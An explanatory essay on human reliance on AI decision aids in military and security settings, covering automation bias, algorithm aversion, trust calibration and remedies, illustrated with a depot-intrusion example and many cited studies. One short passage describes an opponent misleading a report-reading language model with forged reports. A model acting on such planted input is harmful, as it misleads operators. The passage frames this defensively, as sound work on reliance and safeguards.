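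COA-GPT is an experimental system that drafts courses of action in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army discusses the system and accepts that AI can speed up planning, produce more options and reduce staff officers' workload. But he draws on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz to warn against relying too much on algorithms and on what can be measured. The US Army's Command and General Staff School has also tried out a commercial language model, Claude, with unclassified material, according to DVIDS.

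Language models can invent facts, such as a missile's range or a road that doesn't exist. At DASH 3, the organisers watched for such errors and reported none. The tools could draw on a defined set of data that people had prepared, which reduces the risk. Ohlund still warned that a general-purpose model may misinterpret military jargon and abbreviations.

An opponent could also mislead a model that reads reports by giving it forged ones. The accomplice who replayed an old sighting could instead write a new one that gives a plausible reason for sending the south drone away. The adviser should therefore receive only reports that have passed the checks on sender and time, and it should show which reports its proposal depends on.

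#### How many proposals to show

Three hundred proposals per problem are too many for an operator dealing with an intruder at the fence, but a single proposal can hide an important choice. Hung and colleagues suggest that when information is incomplete and uncertain, a range of near-optimal solutions may help people more than one supposedly optimal answer.

Suppose the software hears a noise at the north fence and considers two plans for the spare drone.

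| Plan | Chance of protecting the fence if the noise is the intruder | Chance if it is a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the drone north | 62% | 30% |
| Keep it in the centre | 58% | 52% |

If the software is 90% sure that the noise is the intruder, sending the drone north gives a 58.8% chance and keeping it in the centre 57.4%. An aid that shows only the best plan will send it north, although the two are almost equal. If the probability is *p*, going north is better only when

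0.62*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) > 0.58*p* + 0.52(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 85%. An operator who has heard an accomplice rattle the fence before may well put it lower. The screen could show both plans with that threshold, so that the operator has one question to answer: how likely is it that somebody is really there?

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, recommends limited uses like this one. He told an Air & Space Forces Association conference that when the task is narrow, people still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like and can check the software's work, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

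## How advice changes human judgement

An operator who knows roughly what a good answer looks like can catch some of the software's mistakes, but may also reject correct advice. Reliance is whether people follow, check or override advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and in one experiment the people who reported more trust in an aid followed it less. The RAID wargames couldn't measure reliance because the commanders had to follow the software's general plan.

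### Two predictions for two gates

Suppose the depot's software and the operator each predict every night whether the intruder will try the north or the south gate. The operator is right 70% of the time and the software 80%. Their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong on nights when the software is wrong.

| Who is right | Share of nights |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
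| Only the software | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |
| Only the operator | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |

With two gates, the operator and the software disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 38% of nights. If the operator always follows the software, the team is right on 56% + 24% = 80% of nights. If the operator tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the team is right on 56% + 19% = 75%. An operator who could always tell who was right when they disagreed would reach 56% + 38% = 94%.

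Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An operator who always follows the software is wrong on the 14% of nights when only the operator's own judgement was right. One who never follows it is wrong on the 24% when only the software was right. Complementarity requires the team to do better than either member alone, which here means being right on more than 80% of nights.

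How well must the operator choose to get there? Say the operator insists on their own answer on a share *s* of the nights when only they are right, and on a share *u* of the nights when only the software is. The team is then right with probability

0.56 + 0.14*s* + 0.24(1 − *u*) = 0.80 + 0.14*s* − 0.24*u*.

This is above 0.80 only if *s* is more than 24/14 (about 1.7) times *u*. If an operator overrides good and bad advice at the same rate, the team does worse than the software alone, however low that rate is.

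The 94% also depends on the errors being independent. If the operator and the software misread the same shadows, so that the operator is wrong whenever the software is, even perfect selection gives only 80%. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Beyond Accuracy* that teams often do best when the person and the AI both know how and when to complement each other, so a more accurate AI doesn't guarantee a better team.

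#### When the intruder chooses the nights

Now the intruder learns which conditions confuse the software and comes only then. On those nights the software is right 60% of the time, and we assume the operator is still right 70% of the time.

| What the operator does | Team is right on ordinary nights | Team is right on nights the intruder chose |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 80% | 60% |
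| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 75% | 65% |
| Ignores the software | 70% | 70% |
| Always picks whichever is right | 94% | 88% |

Always following the software was the best of the simple rules but is now the worst, 10 points below having no aid. If the intruder can arrange a share *x* of the nights, always following the software gives 0.8 − 0.2*x*, which falls below the 0.7 for having no aid once *x* exceeds a half.

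*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a decision aid had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An intruder could therefore mislead people more effectively by letting the software be right for a month before exploiting its weakness.

### Ignoring good advice

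Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found a version of it in a game about restaurant bills (*I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 2019). In the game, 529 online participants repeatedly ate out with two simulated companions and split the bill equally. Each diner got 20 points if everyone ordered a hot dog and 13.3 if everyone ordered lobster. Someone who ordered lobster while the others had hot dogs got 24.

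The companions mostly copied the participant's last order, with some built-in betrayal and forgiveness, and their habits changed between the three games. An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated these habits and calculated which dish would yield more in the long run. Participants could see all the information the Guru used, and had to move the mouse over the Guru to get a recommendation. Some groups had a Guru with deliberately distorted estimates.

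| Who chose | Share of choices that were best |
|---|---|
| Guru without added errors | 78% |
| Guru with small errors | 68% |
| Guru with large errors | 60% |
| Participants, on average | 59% |

On average, participants followed the advice in only a third of the rounds, although following even the worst Guru would have worked about as well as using their own judgement. People who said they knew this kind of game followed the advice less and made worse choices, though they reported trusting it more. According to the U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice*, Schaffer thinks this implies that some people would ignore even a flawless AI.

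The gap in performance between self-described experts and everyone else was small, however. A participant one standard deviation above average in reported familiarity followed the advice about 7 percentage points less often, but made the best choice only about 1 percentage point less often. The difference in best choices was statistically significant, but few players would have noticed it. Nextgov's *Trust Me, I'm An Artificial Intelligence From Washington* makes the effect sound much larger, quoting Schaffer as saying that the experts performed "significantly worse than their humbler peers".

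These "experts" were also online workers who rated their own familiarity with abstract games. People who did better on an 11-question test of the rules tended to report less familiarity and made slightly better choices. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some participants may have overstated their trust to be polite. An experienced operator may have better reasons than these self-rated experts for ignoring an aid.

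*Black Box Warfare*, a recent study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting aid, also found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. These details come from the study's abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

Rejecting an accurate aid's advice can be reasonable when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If wrongly attacking a target is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, a person should attack only when at least 90% sure that attacking is right. An aid that is right 80% of the time doesn't justify an attack by itself, and someone who rejects its advice to attack may be weighing the possible harm to civilians.

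Under-reliance has also had terrible results. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Following bad advice

The opposite tendency is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the machine gave no alarm. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the Patriot's tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of leaving the Patriot on automatic settings.

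#### Finding the hostile ship

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) studied reliance in a game fairly similar to pursuit. Each of 126 online participants steered a ship among six others. One was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it from a constant distance. The rest patrolled or headed for invisible targets. Every ship moved at random about a quarter of the time, so a single approach was weak evidence of hostility. Participants had to steer so that the hostile ship's responses would reveal it, which is another case of the dual-control effect. They then named the ship and said whether it was hunting or shadowing.

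The aid counted how many of each ship's moves fitted either behaviour and highlighted the most likely suspect from the sixth move on. Participants were right in 75% of rounds with the aid, up from roughly half without it, and needed about 16 moves instead of 20. But the aid alone was right 87% of the time.

Participants agreed with the aid in 87% of all rounds and in 71% of the rounds when it was wrong. A rough calculation from these averages shows errors in both directions:

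- The aid was wrong in 13% of rounds, and participants followed it in 71% of those, which is about 9% of all rounds.
- That leaves about 78% of all rounds in which they followed correct advice, out of a possible 87%. They therefore rejected correct advice about one time in ten.
- Those rejections lost the team about 9 percentage points. Rejecting wrong advice could win back at most 4, since participants did so in only about 4% of all rounds.

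Part of the 12-point gap may come from the scoring, because participants had to name the behaviour as well as find the ship. They named the behaviour correctly in 93% of the rounds in which they found the ship, which suggests that they found the ship about 81% of the time.

The hostile ship followed a fixed rule that didn't account for how the aid worked. An opponent who understood the aid could mix in enough aimless moves to make a harmless patrol boat look more suspicious.

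#### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In a 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn tested security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the experiment didn't test a real AI system.

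Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also know its limits. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points.

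However, switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch when a well-tested system disagrees.

This also complicates a newer comparison, from May 2025, in which Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets switched in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the others. They switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and made little distinction between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, possibly because of their training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that such training could reduce automation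 bias in the armed forces, although he thought the cadets' training was probably not typical.

But the cadets had also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the other group. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers, whatever they have learned about AI. The cadets' greater sensitivity to testing is better evidence of calibration than their lower rate of switching. That evidence would be stronger if the two groups had been equally good at recognising aircraft.

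### The average over 106 experiments

Individual studies can find almost any combination of these errors, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is expressed as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the combination did better.

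| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
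| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but the stronger of the two would usually have done better alone. Results differed most depending on which was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, adding it made the team better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding them reduced its performance by about half a standard deviation.

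Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to take advice about it. In one of their examples, people did two tasks with the same kind of AI adviser, which was right 73% of the time. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone.

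If the errors were independent, the people judging hotel reviews would have scored about 64% by tossing a coin at every disagreement. They seem to have chosen better than that, but not well enough to make up for the correct advice they rejected.

It's unclear how far these averages apply to the depot. Deciding which gate to cover means choosing between fixed options, and combinations did worse on that kind of task. But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't compare tasks with and without an opponent, and their results varied widely. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job, and their average effect was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from conclusive. The analysis also excluded tasks that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone, such as flying three drones at once.

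The AI systems studied are also old now. When the AI was stronger than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, so better AI could make complementarity harder to achieve unless people change how they use it. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, but chess gives some idea of what may happen.

### What people add in chess

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match. With the computers they drew 3–3. Six games don't prove much, but Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

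An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed the machines. Their good method for using several engines mattered more than their own strength as players.

Chess engines have since become far stronger than any person. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, most games now end in draws, so people have much less room to make a difference. The two-gate example shows why if the software is right 99% of the time and the operator still 70%. Only the software is right on 29.7% of nights, and only the operator on 0.7%. Choosing correctly every time they disagree would raise the score from 99% to 99.7%, but the operator would have to recognise the one disagreement in about 43 in which they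 are right. Wrongly overriding the software on 2.4% of the nights when only it is right would cancel the entire possible gain.

In such a game, a person who only repeats the machine's calculation adds almost nothing, but a person can still contribute information the machine doesn't have. In chess, both players can see the whole board, whereas a depot operator may know that a contractor has left a ladder by the south fence. The person can also notice that the machine is pursuing the wrong goal, or that the opponent has found a way of playing that the machine handles badly.

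That suggests a narrower job for operators, who could leave routine choices to the software. They would override it only for a specific reason, such as information the software lacks, and not just because they would have chosen differently.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases from cars, airliners and air defence, and recommends training, design and procedures to reduce automation bias. In the two-gate example, a remedy should help the operator reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. If it only makes people follow the aid less often, they will reject more good advice too, and if it only makes them follow the aid more often, they will accept more bad advice.

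At the depot it must also be fast. An intruder who runs at 3 metres per second covers the following distances while the operator thinks:

| Remedy | Likely delay | Distance the intruder covers |
|---|---|---|
| Show the aid's confidence | 0.5 seconds for a number | 1.5 metres |
| Ask for the person's answer first | 2 seconds for an easy choice, 7 to 10 for a hard one | 6 metres, or 21 to 30 |
| Slow the decision | 5 seconds | 15 metres |
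| Explain the advice | 0.6 seconds for one sentence | 2 metres |
| Withhold the advice | None | None |

The 0.6 seconds comes from the ship study, and the 7 to 10 seconds are the time limits from the aircraft task. The other delays are assumptions that a designer would have to test.

#### Show confidence

Suppose clear and misty nights are equally common, and the software's 80% accuracy is an average of 95% on clear nights and 65% on misty ones. An operator who is right 70% of the time in both conditions should follow the software on clear nights and ignore it on misty ones. The team is then right on (95% + 70%)/2 = 82.5% of nights. This policy also protects the team if the intruder starts coming only in mist, as long as the software reports less confidence on misty nights.

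In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, displaying confidence made no significant difference on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested one possible reason in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game without an opponent. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence. Then they saw a simulated AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

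The AI's figures were calibrated, so when it showed 60%, the card was red 60% of the time. Such figures can still mislead people. Suppose the AI shows 60% for two equally common kinds of pile, one with 75% red cards and one with 45%. If the visible cards make the second pile look redder, participants will feel surer of red when red is less likely. The AI can't correct this mistake because it shows the same number for both piles.

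Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore want the AI's confidence to be aligned with the person's. Red should never become less likely when both are at least as confident in it as before. If *a* is the AI's confidence in red and *h* the person's, they measure the worst violation as the largest value of

P(red | *a*, *h*) − P(red | *a*′, *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

In the example with two piles, this is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30.

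The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. The worst alignment violation was 0.20 in the least aligned group and 0.06 and 0.10 in two others. When participants' first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups reached the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups had seen differently biased cards, so the benefit may not come from alignment alone.

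A cleaner test comes from a fourth group, which saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group but received AI figures that the researchers had adjusted using data from 302 other participants. The worst violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a better adjustment to produce a larger gain.

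An opponent can bias what the operator sees, much as the researchers did with the cards. For example, a staged noise at the north fence makes the operator more confident in the wrong gate, and an adjustment the designer calculated from quiet nights won't correct the error.

#### Ask for the person's answer first

An operator who answers before seeing the advice can't simply copy it, which helps keep the operator's errors independent of the machine's. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The aircraft and card studies don't show how much answering first helps, because every participant did so.

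In the restaurant game, some participants had to give the Guru their own estimates of the companions' habits before it would advise them. The self-described experts still ignored good advice. But participants who had to supply estimates followed the Guru less when it was faulty, whereas errors made no such difference when the Guru worked automatically. So the extra work may help people notice bad advice, even if it doesn't persuade them to take good advice.

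When a person and an AI answer separately, a rule can choose between their answers. In Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues' *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, a person and an AI each chose how many resources to send to cities in a simulated pandemic, and the team used the more confident answer. In the first of two experiments with 20 people each, people made the best choice about 60% of the time, the AI 65% and the team about 80%. The researchers had partly built in this complementarity, where the team does better than either member alone, because their formula for the AI's confidence included whether its choice was actually the best one. A real adviser wouldn't know that.

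The second experiment added an AI that imitated earlier participants. People trusted it more than the original AI, but teams that used it did worse than it did alone. Nijjar and colleagues think this happened because neither the AI's confidence nor the person's was much of a guide to who was right.

Asking for a person's opinion first need not delay the depot if the software takes a while to calculate. RAID took about two minutes to make each new prediction, and a commander could have given an opinion in that time. During a drone's final approach, there is no time to ask.

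#### Slow the decision

In the ship game, participants who made more moves before answering were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). They may have been more careful in general, so a forced pause might not have the same effect.

Suppose a five-second pause raises the share of right choices from 75% to 82%, but on a share *q* of nights the intruder gets in during the pause. It is worth having only if

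0.82(1 − *q*) > 0.75,

which means that *q* must be below about 8.5%. The intruder can influence *q* by starting to run just as the operator has to decide. Like approval, a pause makes most sense before orders that are hard to undo.

#### Explain the advice

Explanations have had much more attention than their results seem to justify. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) notes that in several studies that reported a benefit, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. Like confidence displays, explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

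Half the participants in the ship game got a one-sentence reason for the aid's choice, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They evidently read it, because they spent 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the move before. The reason raised their trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but Patton and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy or on how often they followed wrong advice. People could usually recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had pointed out the ship, so they may have learned little from the reason.

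When explanations have an effect, they often make people accept more advice. In the restaurant game, the least familiar quarter of participants followed the Guru in about 30% of rounds without explanations and about 40% with them. Explanations didn't sway the most familiar quarter, who became less aware of what their companions were doing. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion. Accepting more advice is useful if the aid is right, but harmful if an opponent has fooled it.

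A little evidence comes from a game with real rivalry, the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports a study of 26 people who knew the rules. In at least 43% of cases, explanations made them more willing to choose a better strategy or less willing to choose a worse one. The study measured what participants said they would choose, and they didn't play the strategies against opponents.

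Feng and Boyd-Graber argue in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022) that a system should vary the kind of explanation it shows, because explanations help in some cases and do harm in others. For the depot, the most useful kind is probably one that gives the operator something to check, such as which drone supposedly sent the false report.

#### Withhold the advice

If the designer knows where the software is weak, the software can be set to hide its predictions there. In the two-gate example, the software is right only 60% of the time on some nights. An operator who always follows it scores 60% on those nights, and hiding the predictions raises that to the operator's own 70%. It also saves the time needed to read them. But an operator who is used to alarms may take the lack of a prediction to mean that nobody is there, so the screen should show "no prediction in these conditions".

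Withholding advice works only for weaknesses the designer has found, and only if the operator can still do the job without it. In the ship game, participants played two final rounds without the aid and did worse than they had before they first used it. Two rounds aren't much evidence of lost skill, but an intruder at the depot may choose a night when the software gives no advice. Regular practice without the software would prepare operators for that and let the designer measure how well they perform unaided.

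## Keeping trust in line with reliability

Operators need to know how reliable the software is to judge when to use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later studies often use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Trust differs from reliance, which is behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is how well the machine does the job. An operator may trust the software but have no time to consult it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because three drones need attention at once. People with high self-confidence and little trust in a machine tend to take manual control, though their confidence may be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour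 and performed exactly as well.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automatic navigation system too much. They didn't intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

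An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose again that the depot's software is right 95% of the time on clear nights and 65% on misty ones. An operator who always expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little on every clear night and too much on every misty one. Lee and See therefore also ask how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability (its resolution) and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment (its specificity). An operator whose trust is specific can rely on the north camera in daylight without also trusting the south camera at dusk.

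### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established ones and found that the answers within each were consistent. But people fill them in afterwards, from memory, so the answers may miss changes in trust during the work. Asking more often would help, though a depot operator can't rate the software while the intruder is running.

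Behaviour gives a more direct record of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants approved or rejected a budget, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and then decided again. The researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following the assistant. This measure is easy to use because it doesn't require a correct answer, but it can't show whether following the assistant was wise.

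Counting how often people agree with a machine is a worse measure. In the earlier two-gate example, the operator and the software agree on 62% of nights even if the operator never looks at the screen.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) added a trust game to its questions. Each participant got 100 points and could send any number of them to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. The amount sent was the measure of trust, but it must also depend on how much a person likes to gamble. Participants also knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so someone who thought it extremely capable might have sent nothing.

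Physiological signals can measure trust continuously without interrupting anyone. Hu and colleagues tried to tell trust from distrust using brain waves and the skin's electrical response, while Lu and Sarter used eye movements, such as how long the eyes rest on one spot. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, warn that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. An opponent probably makes the signals harder to interpret, because an operator's skin may react to the opponent as well as to doubts about the software.

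These measures capture different things, so they can disagree even when none is faulty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately recorded whether people spotted errors in an AI's reasoning, whether they agreed with its verdict and how much they said they trusted it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts.

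Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. They argue that trust scores don't measure this. A depot designer should therefore record the operator's decisions and whether the software was right, and use the trust questionnaire to help explain those decisions. For example, if an operator reports low trust but accepts every proposal, the cause may be overwork.

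### A simple model of trust over time

A questionnaire at the end of a trial also can't show how trust got there. Guo and Yang estimate it after every task from the machine's record of successes and failures. Their formula is

trust = *a*/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* start at values that reflect the person's initial attitude. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which statisticians often use to describe uncertainty about a probability. The model fits the starting values and the two amounts to each person, and in Guo and Yang's data a failure generally counted for more than a success.

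For illustration, suppose *a* starts at 3 and *b* at 1, a success adds 1 to *a*, and a failure adds 3 to *b*.

| What has happened | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three successes | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Then one failure | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Then 6 successes | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Then 12 more successes | 24 | 4 | 0.86 |

One failure lowers trust from 0.86 to 0.60, and it takes 18 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.86. If the machine makes one prediction a night, recovery takes more than two weeks.

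In general, recovering from a failure takes 3*a*/*b* successes, where *a* and *b* are the values before the failure. Recovery takes longer when trust was higher. At a trust of 0.95, *a* is 19 times *b*, so recovery takes 57 successes. Experience makes the drop smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. With *a* = 60 and *b* = 10, trust is again 0.86 and a failure lowers it only to 0.82, but recovery still takes 18 successes.

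If the machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r*/(*r* + 3(1 − *r*)).

Trust is 0.75 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time. It stays below reliability because failures count three times as much as successes. But a person who gives a trust rating of 0.57 isn't necessarily predicting that the machine will be right 57% of the time, so the gap doesn't prove that their trust is badly calibrated.

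Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The automatic threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used data from the other 38 people, that person's first ten reports and every tenth report after that. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. To compare all three on equal terms, the researchers removed some behavioural information from the older models, which might do better in their original form.

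The model's error rose to 0.085 when it got a report only every 25 trials, so using the model reduces but doesn't remove the need to ask people about their trust. The model also didn't fit some people whose trust fluctuated widely, or four participants who almost always reported very low trust. Calculating how many successes the machine needs is useless for someone like that.

### When the opponent chooses the failures

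Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's reliability is constant and that everyone learns immediately whether it succeeded. The threats in the drone images did not adapt to the detector, but an intruder at the depot can study the software and choose when it fails, so its reliability may not stay constant.

Suppose the software has been right on 95 nights out of 100. With the illustrative numbers, *a* is 98, *b* is 16 and trust is 0.86. The intruder then finds a trick that fools the software every time. After five failures in a row, trust is still 0.76, because the formula gives old successes as much weight as recent ones. Lee and See report that people's trust also takes time to respond to a fault.

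The intruder can also lower the operator's trust. If the software has succeeded three times since the start, three false alarms reduce trust from 0.86 to 0.38. An accomplice could easily cause them by rattling the fence on three evenings, and the operator may then ignore the alarm on the fourth, when the intruder comes.

Quiet nights are also a problem, because nobody learns whether the software would have detected an intruder. If the operator counts 30 quiet nights as 30 successes, trust rises from 0.75 to 0.97 without any test. The operator should count only occasions when the software could have failed, such as a real intrusion attempt or a drill with a colleague at the treeline.

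The formula also gives the same answer whatever the order of events. Lee and See cite evidence that people trust a machine less if it starts badly and improves than if it starts well, even when its later reliability is the same. A small fault with unpredictable results can also damage trust more than a large but constant error, because people can learn to work around the constant one. An intruder who wants the operator to stop relying on the software may therefore do better with several small, puzzling errors than with one big one.

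### How results colour judgement

People also have to decide which machine to credit or blame, and this is hard when a decision's effects appear later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game against a scripted opponent. Each of 26 participants commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. Once a minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the participant's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Each participant played six games of up to seven minutes.

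Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, participants who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even when they kept the same defence. They often did not move towards the most effective defence.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but a participant might delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming the adviser who recommended it. After each game, participants rated their trust in both advisers and described their mistakes, but the analysis used only their moves and scores. The researchers also identified the best defence from the results of the games but didn't prove that it was optimal.

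The experiment also shows why a player's score is a poor measure of an adviser. Participants had poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games. They generally scored higher in the easy games, so anyone who judged the advisers by score would have preferred the worse ones.

Likewise, after the false report at the depot, the operator might blame the south drone for leaving its gate, although it was obeying an order. Parakh and Feigh suggest that interfaces should show what each decision contributed to the result. At the depot, a replay could show who reported what, which reports the software removed and when the gap opened.

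#### Winners' ratings in chess

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) asked 21 club players about an AI teammate after one game of hand-and-brain chess. The teammate was again the human-like engine Maia, and the opponent was a program roughly as strong as the participant. Before each move, participants chose whether to name the type of piece or pick the move. They won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4.

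| Rating of the AI teammate (0 to 6) | Winners | Others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the player's own strategy | 3.29 | 2.53 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 3.36 | 2.44 | 0.117 |
| Team cohesion | 2.82 | 1.94 | 0.025 |

Winners tended to rate the AI's moves as better aligned, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in trust and satisfaction. Only the difference in cohesion was significant, and one result at that level out of four comparisons is weak evidence.

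The AI may have played better in the games its team won, so even a clear difference wouldn't prove that winning had influenced the ratings. A larger study could check this by having a strong chess engine score the AI's moves, then comparing the ratings given by players who got equally good moves but different results.

In interviews, some players said they lost trust after a few bad moves, much as strange moves had reduced trust in the unpopular Hanabi agent. One lost a knight early and spent the rest of the game limiting what the AI could do. Another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. When a piece was under attack, a third let the AI choose which type of piece to move, to see whether it would notice the threat. An operator could test a drone in a similar way on a quiet night, when a mistake would do no harm.

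### Training and warnings

Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which the attempts had a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means lowering people's trust.

Training can show operators how the machine fails before a failure matters. Lee and See describe how training helped air traffic controllers match their trust in a decision aid to the situations where it was reliable. Pilots who knew that a system for predicting aircraft positions was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. People who expect a machine to be perfect may stop using it once they see it make a mistake.

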